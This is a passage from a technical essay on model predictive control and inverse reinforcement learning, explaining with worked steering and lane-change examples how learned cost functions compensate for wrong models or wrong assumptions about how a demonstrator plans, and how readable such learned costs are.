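The bracketed term is the model's error, measured in future cost. It is negative when the model overestimates future cost and positive when the model underestimates it. If the model is correct, the term is zero and only the designer's cost remains, so everything the theorem adds to that cost compensates for the model's error.

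The proof takes a few lines. Let the planner predict the states $\hat s_0=s,\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_N$ under the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}$. Each stage cost subtracts the value of the next predicted state, and the terminal cost adds the last of these values back. Regrouping the sum gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\gamma^N V^*(\hat s_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\,\hat\ell(\hat s_k,a_k)\Big]=Q^*(s,a_0)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(Q^*(\hat s_k,a_k)-V^*(\hat s_k)\big)\Big].$$

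None of the differences on the right can be negative, because $V^*$ is the minimum of $Q^*$. The best real policy makes them all zero and also minimises $Q^*(s,a_0)$, so it is the best plan, and the planner's lowest total is $V^*(s)$. The predicted states may be wrong from the first step on, but they no longer affect which first action is best.

### Steering with a wrong model

The steering example illustrates such a cost. Let the designer's cost be $s^2+2a^2$, with no discount and an infinite horizon. The vehicle actually moves from $s$ to $s+a$, and the best policy, $a=-0.5s$, has a total cost of $2.00s^2$.

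Suppose the model predicts $1.2s+a$ instead, as if the road fell away on both sides of the centre and carried the vehicle outwards. A planner that minimises the designer's cost with this model steers too hard, and the real total rises to $2.15s^2$. To find the cost that repairs the behaviour, first work out

$$Q^*(s,a)=s^2+2a^2+2(s+a)^2=3s^2+4sa+4a^2 ,$$

then subtract $2(1.2s+a)^2$, the value of the predicted state. This leaves $0.12s^2-0.8sa+2a^2$, which restores the best policy. The last row of the table shows what happens if engineers later correct the model but keep that cost.

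| Model's prediction | Stage cost in the planner | Policy | Real total of the designer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s+a$ (correct) | $s^2+2a^2$ | $-0.50s$ | $2.00s^2$ |
| $1.2s+a$ | $s^2+2a^2$ | $-0.68s$ | $2.15s^2$ |
| $1.2s+a$ | $0.12s^2-0.8sa+2a^2$ | $-0.50s$ | $2.00s^2$ |
| $s+a$ (correct) | $0.12s^2-0.8sa+2a^2$ | $-0.20s$ | $3.00s^2$ |

The compensation improved the result by $0.15s^2$ while the model was wrong, but worsens it by $1.00s^2$ once the model is right. The old model exaggerated how far the vehicle would drift, so tuning reduced the penalty for being off-centre. The corrected model doesn't exaggerate the drift, but the planner still uses the reduced penalty, so the vehicle returns to the centre too slowly.

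The tuned cost is also unfaithful. If two real runs start one metre off-centre, one steering by $-0.5s$ and the other by $-0.2s$, the designer's cost is 2.00 for the first and 3.00 for the second. The tuned cost is 1.36 and 1.00, so it ranks the slower return as better. Someone who read the weight of 0.12 would conclude that the designers hardly minded whether the vehicle kept to the centre.

A larger model error produces a stranger cost. If the model predicts $1.4s+a$, the theorem requires a cost of $-0.92s^2-1.6sa+2a^2$. A vehicle that sits one metre off-centre without steering then has a cost of $-0.92$ at every step, which appears to reward being away from the target. The weight on $s^2$ turns negative once the model's coefficient exceeds about 1.22. With the terminal cost $2s^2$, the planner still steers perfectly. But if engineers then correct only the model, a planner that looks three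 steps ahead will steer outwards, taking a vehicle from 1 metre off-centre to 1.56 metres.

Checking for negative weights would not reliably detect this, because cost rotation can turn the same cost into one that is positive everywhere except at the origin, such as $0.616s^2+2.88sa+3.6a^2$ with terminal cost $0.4s^2$.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

The theorem assumes that $V^*$ is finite at every state the model predicts under the best real policy. Gros and Zanon give forbidden states an infinite cost, so if the model predicts that even the best steering will take the vehicle off the road, no finite correction to the cost can offset that penalty.

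The planner also needs the right terminal cost, unless its horizon is infinite and the discounted value of the predicted state, $\gamma^N V^*(\hat s_N)$, shrinks to zero. Gros and Zanon interpret this as a stability condition, meaning that the predicted motion must settle under the best real policy. Their example uses the same vehicle equations with $2s+a$ as the model. Under the best policy, $-0.5s$, this model predicts that the distance grows by half at each step. The theorem's formula gives the cost $-5s^2-4sa+2a^2$, but a planner restricted to plans that settle chooses $a=-\tfrac43 s$ instead of $-0.5s$. On the real road, that policy would cost about $5.1s^2$.

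*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, 2022) explains that, in practice, the condition requires the model not to diverge under the real system's best policy, which is more likely if the model is close to reality. But checking the best policy alone isn't enough. Under that policy, $-0.5s$, the 1.4 model passes because it predicts that the distance shrinks by 10% at each step. Yet without a terminal cost, a plan that never steers collects a growing credit as the predicted distance increases by 40% per step, so the planner finds no lowest cost.

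The hardest condition to meet is that the tuned cost must be flexible enough to represent $\hat\ell$. Gros and Zanon write that suitable parameters do not exist in most non-trivial practical cases. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, also consider this condition rarely met. Even where suitable parameters exist, computing them requires $Q^*$ and $V^*$, and anyone who had those functions could choose the best action without a planner. Gros and Zanon therefore use reinforcement learning to adjust a simpler cost and accept an imperfect result.

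A simpler cost can sometimes be enough for good behaviour. If engineers forbid the product $sa$ in the steering example, no cost matches the theorem's formula for the 1.2 model. But $0.23s^2+2a^2$ still produces $a=-0.5s$, although the planner's totals are then wrong. An engineer who saw the weight of 0.23 would have no reason to suspect that it makes up for a wrong model.

### Tests in simulation

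Bahari Kordabad and colleagues extended the theorem to planners that do not discount future costs, even if the designer's cost is discounted. They tested it on an investment problem in which the amount invested, $a$, becomes the next period's capital. The planner's model wrongly predicted capital of $0.8a$. With the cost from the theorem and a ten-step horizon, the planner's policy and totals matched the true optimum.

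That match is weaker evidence about wrong models than it appears. In this problem $V^*$ is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of capital, so the model error, which multiplies predicted capital by 0.8, shifts the value of every plan by the same amount and could not have changed which plan the planner chose. The new cost instead corrected for the planner's missing discount.

Gros and Zanon tested learning on a more demanding problem, a linear system with two state variables. The target for the first variable lay exactly on its lower limit, and a random disturbance kept pushing it below that limit, which incurred a heavy penalty. Among other errors, the model predicted that the second variable would stay constant without control, when it actually grew by 10% per step. Training could adjust the model, the limits and the linear terms of the cost, but not the quadratic weights.

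At first the system often broke its limit, which prompted large control actions. Training largely stopped these violations, mostly by changing the linear cost terms and adding a constant offset to the model. The model's matrices did not converge to those of the real system, so the improvement did not come from learning the system's dynamics. Some of the offset may have been accurate, since the disturbance lowered the first variable by 0.05 on average, but training did not require it to be. When Gros and Zanon froze the model, training improved control mainly by tightening the limits, and performance was worse than when the model could also change.

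Their simulated evaporator gives better evidence of the tuning's purpose. Training reduced its economic cost by about 7%. The planner treated the feed concentration, a flow rate and two temperatures as constant, but in the plant they varied randomly, which could push the product's concentration below its required minimum of 25%. The tuned planner reduced these violations by keeping the concentration higher.

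Gros and Zanon then removed the random variation so that the model was exactly right, and trained again from the same starting point. The parameters hardly changed, as one would expect if the earlier changes had compensated for the difference between the model and the plant. But this is only one comparison, and it began with a cost that already suited the model. When training started from a naive cost, it had not converged after 100,000 samples.

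### When training changes the model instead

Learning can also build compensation into the prediction model. In *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) describe an experiment with a linear system and a quadratic reward, in which reinforcement learning adjusted only the two matrices of the planner's model. Performance, averaged over 100 runs, approached the best possible, but both matrices moved gradually further from those of the real system. An engineer who judged the model's accuracy by control performance would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more accurate.

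A likely reason is that many models lead to the same actions. In the steering example, a planner with the designer's cost and the model $0.95s+0.3a$ chooses $a=-0.5s$. Steering has less than a third of its real effect in this model, but the planner still drives perfectly. Good performance therefore does not favour the true model, and small training updates can move the matrices away from it. Banker and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the drift may have compensated for other limits of the planner.

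When training may change the cost and the model together, the possibilities multiply. If the steering model is $ms+a$ for any number $m$, the theorem gives the stage cost

$$(3-2m^2)\,s^2+(4-4m)\,sa+2a^2 .$$

With the terminal cost $2s^2$, every such pair of model and weight steers perfectly, so driving the vehicle gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. Where training stops along this line depends on where it started and on details of the algorithm. A learned weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the model learned alongside it.

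Engineers still have a good reason to tune both the cost and the model. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues point out that the required cost depends on the model, so adjusting the model can make it possible to express that cost with a simple formula. For an inverted pendulum, they tuned a quadratic cost along with the rod length in the planner's model. Gros and Zanon's frozen-model result on a linear system also suggests that tuning the model as well as the cost improves control.

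The theorem gives another reason not to read the humanoid's weights as preferences. The theorem's cost gives exactly the right total for every action, however heavily it compensates for the model. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, the gap between predicted and measured totals narrowed quickly in the first rounds of training and then levelled off, but this narrowing doesn't show that the weights are preferences.

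Like Reiter and colleagues, Banker and colleagues worry that such joint training makes a planner's parts hard to interpret. Their modular alternative is a form of aligned learning in which engineers also write the stage cost and constraints, and reinforcement learning supplies only the terminal cost. On a simulated chemical reactor, a conventional planner stayed within its limits but never reached the target concentration. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone reached the target but broke the limits on the way. A planner that used the learned value function as its terminal cost reached the target within the limits.

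The modular method cannot correct the stage cost. Its terminal cost also depends on the simulator used for training, so it may be wrong on the real plant.

### Models that only have to predict value

Engineers can also keep the designer's cost unchanged and choose a model that makes correction unnecessary. Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, worked out when this is possible for MPC, and Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, applied the result to sequential decisions in general. It is sufficient that, for every state and action,

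$$\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\big]-\mathbb E\big[V^*(\hat s')\big]=\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is a constant. The left side is the same bracket that corrected the stage cost in Gros and Zanon's theorem. If it is constant, the correction adds the same amount to every step and cannot change the best plan, so engineers may leave it out. Such a model has to predict how good the next state will be, but not what the state will be.

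Both studies also give a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Roughly, in every state, the actions that are best under the model must be the ones that are best in reality. The steering model $0.95s+0.3a$ meets only this weaker condition, because its future costs are wrong but the right action still has the lowest cost.

Fitting a model to data does not ensure either condition. Anand and colleagues simulated a battery that buys energy at twice the price at which it sells, while random local use and production change its charge. They gave the planner a model that predicted the average next charge exactly. The planner's policy still differed markedly from the best one, because good trading uses much of the battery's range and reaches its lower limit. Near such a limit, a small random loss of charge costs far more than an equal gain saves, so the planner cannot reliably estimate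 the average cost from the average charge. Average predictions work better for tracking tasks, in which the system stays in a narrow region with a smooth cost.

According to Anand and colleagues, several leading reinforcement learning methods train their models to give accurate values, which amounts to aiming for $\Delta=0$. The best-known example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which trains its model to predict rewards, future value and good moves. It does not require the model's internal states to represent the board or the screen.

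In the steering example, the lowest total, $2s^2$, is the same at equal distances on either side of the lane's centre. A value-equivalent model can therefore predict $-(s+a)$, which places the vehicle on the wrong side of the centre but still gives every future the right value. With the designer's original cost, the planner steers perfectly. A map of its plan would show the vehicle weaving from side to side, although it really approaches the centre from one side.

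This arrangement keeps the cost faithful, but it makes behaviour harder to predict from the cost, because a person also needs to know what the model's states mean. The model is also tied to the cost it was trained with. If the designers later want the vehicle to stay half a metre to the right of the centre, the two sides no longer have equal value, and the mirrored model gives the wrong answers. The model could even encode part of the goal.

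Anand and colleagues recognise that many models meet their conditions. They recommend choosing one whose predictions could really occur, which would exclude the mirrored model. They prove that a suitable deterministic model exists if $V^*$ is continuous and the possible next states form a connected set. They suggest fitting a model to data first and then adjusting it by reinforcement learning, but without an explicit constraint, the second step may undo some of the accuracy gained in the first.

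### What engineers can still guarantee

The theorem guarantees that a suitable cost exists under its conditions, but not that training will find it. Gros and Zanon note that their learning method may miss the best parameters, as can most reinforcement learning with nonlinear functions. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni propose combining the gradient from reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, partly to tune with fewer trials on the real system and partly to make those trials safer.

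A positive stage cost guarantees stability only for the model, and Gros and Zanon explicitly leave the real process to future work. With the model $s+a$ and the designer's cost, the steering planner provably brings the vehicle to rest at the centre in the model. If the real steering is five times as strong as the model assumes, the action $-0.5s$ takes the vehicle further from the centre at each step, from 1 metre on one side to 1.5 metres on the other, and then to 2.25 metres on the first side.

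Limits on actions are safer. A planner with a cap on braking force will obey it however wrong its model is, provided that training cannot change the cap. Limits on the resulting states, such as the distance to another car, depend on the model's predictions. Banker and colleagues warn that a model tuned for performance may predict too poorly to enforce these limits, and that the policies tried during training may be unsafe or unstable. They cite a method that adds safety constraints to the learning, but only for robust linear MPC, which plans for a range of possible disturbances. Its guarantee depends on the real disturbances staying within that range.

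Where proofs are unavailable, engineers can monitor the running system. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) monitored a detailed simulation of a district heating network. They recorded 35 days of acceptable operation and described it by eight features: the averages and variances of efficiency, cost, constraint violations and heat demand. The monitor measured how far each later 12-hour window was from that record, accounting for how the features normally vary together. Training began only after the distance had stayed above a threshold for three days.

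Mallick and colleagues kept the known energy cost fixed and let training adjust only added terms and safety margins, which started at zero. They tested three faults: water supplied one degree cooler than the controller requested, heat demand slightly outside the range used to fit the model, and heat demand further outside that range. For the first two faults, the added terms restored acceptable operation by about the eighth day. In the case they examined closely, temperature swings became smaller and efficiency fell slightly. The added terms could not restore acceptable operation after the larger change in demand.

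The monitor can detect unusual operation, but not whether the cost still expresses what the designers want. A compensated cost that keeps the network running normally would raise no alarm. The step that follows a failed repair protects the cost's meaning in this scheme. When tuning could not restore acceptable operation, the controller refitted its model to new data and reset all the added terms to zero, so no correction for the old model remained in the planner with the new one.

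## Inferring a goal from a demonstrator whose way of planning is unknown

The engineers of the heating network could reset their corrections because they knew how their own controller planned, but nobody knows exactly how a person plans. When a car learns its cost from human driving, as Phan-Minh and colleagues' car did, training requires assumptions about how the drivers chose their actions: how far ahead they looked, what they believed about the road, and how often they made mistakes. If those assumptions are wrong, the learned cost changes to compensate.

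### A driver who looks ten seconds ahead

Suppose a driver minds a lane change as much as losing 2 seconds, and looks 10 seconds ahead. Behind a car going 10% slower than she would like, she would lose 1 second over those 10 seconds, so she stays. Behind a car going 30% slower, she would lose 3 seconds, so she changes lanes. Her threshold is 20%, where she would lose 2 seconds.

A learner watches her for months and finds this threshold exactly. But it fits her behaviour using a planner that looks 30 seconds ahead, and assumes she does too. Over 30 seconds, following a car that is 20% slower loses 6 seconds. The planner matches her threshold only if its lane-change cost is 6, so training finds that value. In this example, the inferred cost is always the true cost times the assumed horizon divided by the real horizon.

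The planner now copies the driver perfectly behind slow cars. The mistake appears when a stopped van blocks the lane for 4 seconds. She changes lanes because 2 is less than 4, but the planner waits because 6 is more than 4.

The same thing happens with any difference in planning. Write $D$ for the way the person plans, $P$ for the machine's planner and $C$ for what the person wants. The person's behaviour is $D(C)$, and training looks for a cost $J_\theta$ such that

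$$P(J_\theta)=D(C).$$

Training can change the cost $J_\theta$ but not the planner $P$, so the cost has to compensate for any difference between $P$ and the demonstrator's way of planning, $D$. Engineers compensate in the same way when they tune a cost around a weak planner. Here the planner looks further ahead than the person, and the learned cost makes up for this by penalizing lane changes, as if the person disliked them.

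Learning the horizon as well as the cost does not by itself solve the problem, because a cost of 2 with a horizon of 10 seconds gives the same threshold as a cost of 6 with a horizon of 30 seconds. The table lists these two explanations of the same driving, along with three stranger ones.

| How the driver plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Looks 10 seconds ahead, picks the lowest cost | A lane change costs 2, each lost second costs 1 |
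| Looks 30 seconds ahead, picks the lowest cost | A lane change costs 6, each lost second costs 1 |
| Looks 10 seconds ahead, picks the *highest* cost | A lane change costs −2, each lost second costs −1 |
| Considers only the present action, picks the lowest cost | Anything other than what she does costs 1 |
| Follows her 20% rule whatever the costs are | Nothing: every cost is zero |

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

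Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general form of this problem. They describe a person as a reward $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which can be any function from rewards to policies. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it has nothing left to observe.

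Without further assumptions about the planner, every reward is compatible with the policy, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs $\pi$, as in the last row of the table. Watching the same person in a second setting can often remove the ambiguity when the planner is known, but it may not when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

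The usual answer to such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair $(p, R)$ by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running $p$ on $R$ gives $\pi$, so the program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need little more than a program for the driver's policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

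The third row is hardly more complex than the first, since it adds only two minus signs. The reversed planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the reversed planner with the reversed reward gives the same behaviour. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. The argument applies only to languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that simplicity still fails to identify the right pair when running time is counted as well as length.

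They conjecture, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair must describe every bias in numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the problem of the reversed pair remains.

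### Assumptions and evidence that can help

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption is that people usually act in roughly sensible ways given their goals, which rules out the driver who seeks the highest cost. It cannot be used to tell a driver who plans 10 seconds ahead from one who plans 30 seconds ahead, since both are sensible.

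A learner that knows a demonstrator's particular bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so a learner can't tell from this choice which reward is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which a learner that knows about the optimism can then identify. But a learner that wrongly believes the person is rational would misread the optimist's choice.

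Other situations, such as the stopped van, can also separate the explanations. The whole delay falls within both horizons, so the driver's response reveals her real cost. She changes lanes for any blockage longer than 2 seconds, while the 30-second explanation predicts a threshold of 6 seconds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) takes a related approach, using several experts who share one reward but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In many applications, both the reward and the discount factors can be identified. However, the assumption of a shared reward would be hard to check with real drivers.

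Some researchers instead choose the horizon to help the learned reward generalise. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with few demonstrations, assuming a shorter horizon gives a reward that generalises better to unseen states, and it proposes learning the reward and the horizon together. This is sensible for imitation, but a horizon that generalises well may not be the one the demonstrator used, and in the lane-change example the inferred cost depends directly on the assumed horizon.

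A learner can also ask for judgments instead of watching actions. Suppose the learner shows the driver two finished 30-second drives, one spent behind a car 10% slower and one with a lane change. The first loses 3 seconds, and she dislikes a lane change as much as losing 2 seconds, so she should prefer the second drive, although she would have stayed behind the slower car if she had been driving. Because both drives are over, she doesn't have to look ahead, so a short planning horizon need not bias her judgment, though other biases may remain.

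Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining the demonstrator's internal algorithm. In their example, a poker player named Alice might call a bet because she wants the money and thinks she has the stronger hand, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and thinks she has the weaker one. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produced it would differ. Reading that algorithm shows which explanation is right only if its variables mean what their names suggest.

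### Training a planner to have the demonstrator's biases

Biases can also be learned from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the rounds of a standard planning algorithm. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either its way of planning or the reward it receives until its policy matches the demonstrator's.

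The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares, where moves sometimes failed. One demonstrator planned optimally, and another looked only a few steps ahead. One was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of them was aware of its future temptations. The other six were noisy versions of these, which usually took the action they rated best but sometimes took a worse one.

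Every method assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption is not enough, because a reversed planner can also be consistent across tasks, so Shah and colleagues tried two more. In one method, the learner used the known true rewards for 7,000 tasks to learn how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 others. The second method had no known rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

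They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring what fraction of the best possible true reward the plan earned. The table shows averages of their results.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, neural planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased, neural planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
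| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the biases scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the better of the two fixed assumptions tested with the same network. Shah and colleagues nevertheless judge that the neural planner's inaccuracy "dwarfed" this benefit. The results for noise-free demonstrators support that judgment, since an exact planner that wrongly assumed these demonstrators were optimal scored about 9 points higher than the learned planners. Its lowest score in this group was 87.5%, with the short-sighted demonstrator. The exact planner did far worse with noisy demonstrators because it treated every slip as deliberate.

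The learner with neither known rewards nor an optimal start most clearly illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves with 72% accuracy, the highest of any method, but planning with its inferred reward earned almost no true reward. A team choosing among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned least about the goal.

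All the demonstrators were simulated, with known rewards and biases that stayed the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues expect that people may have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine their methods' shared assumption that biases stay the same. A differentiable MPC planner could avoid the neural network's inaccuracy, but because an engineer decides how it plans, it could learn only the biases that its adjustable parameters can express, such as a different horizon.

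### How much a small error matters

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so the size of the resulting errors matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models of behaviour can tolerate. If a learner assumes perfect optimality, any misspecification removes the guarantee that it will find a reward with the right best policies. A learner that uses the usual exponential formula, in which worse mistakes are rarer, is more robust. Even if the demonstrator's mistakes don't follow the formula, it still finds the right best policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It recovers the ranking of all policies only if the formula is right, although it may be wrong about how noisy the demonstrator is.

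Even the broader guarantee does not cover the lane-changing driver. She usually stays behind a car that is 10% slower, although changing lanes would be better over 30 seconds by her own costs.

Under either model, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the right best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even nearly correct values don't guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that they would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to lie within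 any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for the dynamics.

For example, suppose a person planning a route with two legs multiplies the cost of the second leg by a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 90 to the cost of the first leg and subtracting 100 from the second leaves this person's total unchanged, because $90-0.9\times100=0$. With a discount factor of 0.91, the same changes lower the total by 1, and changes of 9,000 and 10,000 lower it by 100. The person behaves the same way with or without these changes, so the learner cannot rule them out by observing that behaviour.

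Their example for dynamics is a grid where a step to the right may slip diagonally. Two rewards can be identical on average for someone who slips, but for someone who never slips, one reward favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

A third theorem shows that if the model of behaviour is continuous, as the noisy models are, two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders can produce almost identical policies. For example, someone with a very weak preference acts almost at random, and would act much the same if that preference were reversed. A slight error in estimating the policy from the observed behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred reward.

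These worst-case results rely on a wide choice of rewards. An engineer who allows only a few weights would exclude the route's enormous cancelling charges. The steering example shows what can happen under that restriction. A person who wants what the designers wanted, $s^2+2a^2$, but believes that the vehicle drifts outwards, so that its next position is $1.2s+a$ instead of $s+a$, will steer by $-0.68s$. A learner that has the correct model and fits only the weight on $s^2$ will find 2.9 instead of 1, so it overstates almost threefold how much the person cares about staying centred. If the person believes $1.02s+a$, the learned weight is 1.11. A 2% error in the belief thus becomes an 11% error in the learned weight, which is still far from the worst case.

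Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set includes the true reward. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found in experiments that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### Inferring costs from human movement

Researchers who study human movement face these problems with real people. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings used in a 2011 study by Berret and colleagues. Fifteen seated people reached for a vertical bar from five starting postures, 20 times each, moving only the shoulder and elbow. The new analysis combined seven candidate costs, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque,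 and let their weights vary during the movement.

With the fixed weights from 2011, predicted joint angles were off by an average of 15.4 degrees. Varying weights, fitted separately to each person and posture, reduced the error to 9.6 degrees. Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted a single set of varying weights to everyone and report that it reduced the error by about 27%, but the errors they list for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 19%.

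The two studies disagree about what people minimise. Berret and colleagues gave energy a leading role, whereas Mehrdad and colleagues find that energy hardly matters and joint acceleration dominates, particularly at the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that many mixtures of costs fit equally badly when errors are as large as those from 2011, so the energy explanation may not be identifiable. Their own explanation is open to a similar doubt, because their errors are smaller but still considerable, and their method fits seven weights for every two time steps, during which only eight numbers describe the arm's motion. The shared cost is better evidence than the individual costs, since the same weights had to fit 75 movements by 15 people.

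The acceleration weight may also reflect a difference between the planner and the person. The planner's model of the arm has no noise, but real muscles produce more noise when commands are stronger. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that limiting acceleration helps to reduce this noise. If so, someone who cared only about hitting the target would still accelerate gently, and a noise-free planner could match that only by penalizing acceleration. The learned cost would then misrepresent a property of muscles as a preference for smooth movement.

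One remedy is to model the noise. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, inferred costs while allowing for noise that grows with the strength of the command. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extended the approach to people who also perceive their surroundings imperfectly, and showed that it can separate perceptual uncertainty from costs. Researchers can also test an inferred cost by using it under new conditions. *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* describes inferring a "cost of time" from how long people moving alone take to make wrist movements of different sizes, then using it in a model to predict how pairs move together.

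A cost can also be mistaken for a limitation. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, studied people who followed a moving target with a computer mouse. Earlier researchers had modelled only perception, and they estimated that people saw the target much less well than conventional tests indicated. A person may lag behind the target both because it is hard to see and because moving the mouse takes effort, but a model that leaves out effort attributes the whole lag to poor vision.

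Straub and Rothkopf compared four models. The first included only perception, and the others successively added noisy movement, the cost of effort, and mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. In simulations, models without effort and movement noise overestimated perceptual uncertainty. On data from three earlier experiments, the evidence strongly favoured their approach over models of perception alone. But even the fullest model assumes that people plan optimally given their beliefs and costs. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge that what looks like a mistaken belief may come from constraints on planning.

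## What people can read from a learned cost

When researchers infer a cost from reaching arms or human driving, the result is often a list of numbers, and people naturally try to read it. Many papers on self-driving cars call their learned costs "interpretable" and present this as an advantage. The obvious test is to show people the cost and ask what the car will do next, but the studies that introduced the main designs don't include one. Their evidence is the names of the terms, pictures, or good scores for other parts of the system.

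Researchers have run this kind of test on other explanations. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to anticipate the actions of a simulated racing car. Only one group saw an explanation, which consisted of typical situations. The two groups gave similar ratings in familiar scenes. Researchers could test a table of weights the same way.

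There are many candidates besides Aurora's Proposer-Ranker. *PlannerForge* (2026), which uses language models to test research planners, covers Frenetix, which has thirteen named weights, and MP-RBFN, which has seven. It offers presets such as Comfort and Safety for both, but the planners have different cost terms, so the same preset name refers to a different list of weights in each.

In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model turns a user's request into cost weights and describes in plain words how the driving will change. The planner adopts the weights only once the user agrees. Because the user approves a description, this safeguard works only if the language model can predict from the weights how the car will drive.

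### Named terms with learned weights

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) gives the usual argument for readability, that a weighted sum of named features is interpretable by its form. Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019) built a planner with this kind of cost at Uber, described in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Its 30 terms cover features such as headway, yielding to pedestrians, lane boundaries and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Their training method keeps every weight positive, so a reader at least knows that no penalty has turned into a reward.

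The planner stayed closest to the human driver's path when it had the most weights. A second version had separate weights for keeping lane, changing left and changing right, 90 in all. A third also had separate weights for each of 21 time steps, for a total of 1,890. After three seconds, the simplest version's plans were 1.99 metres from the human driver's path on average, and the largest version's were 1.50 metres away. Sadat and colleagues remark that nobody could realistically tune so many weights by hand. Predicting a lane change from them would be no easier, since jerk alone has 63 weights.

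Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, used only nine weights and published them. Their planner, DIPP, learned seven by imitating human drivers in Waymo's driving data. The researchers fixed the other two at a high value so they would act as constraints.

| Term | Hand-tuned weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
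| Difference from the speed limit | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Rate of steering | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Heading error | 5 | 3.23 |
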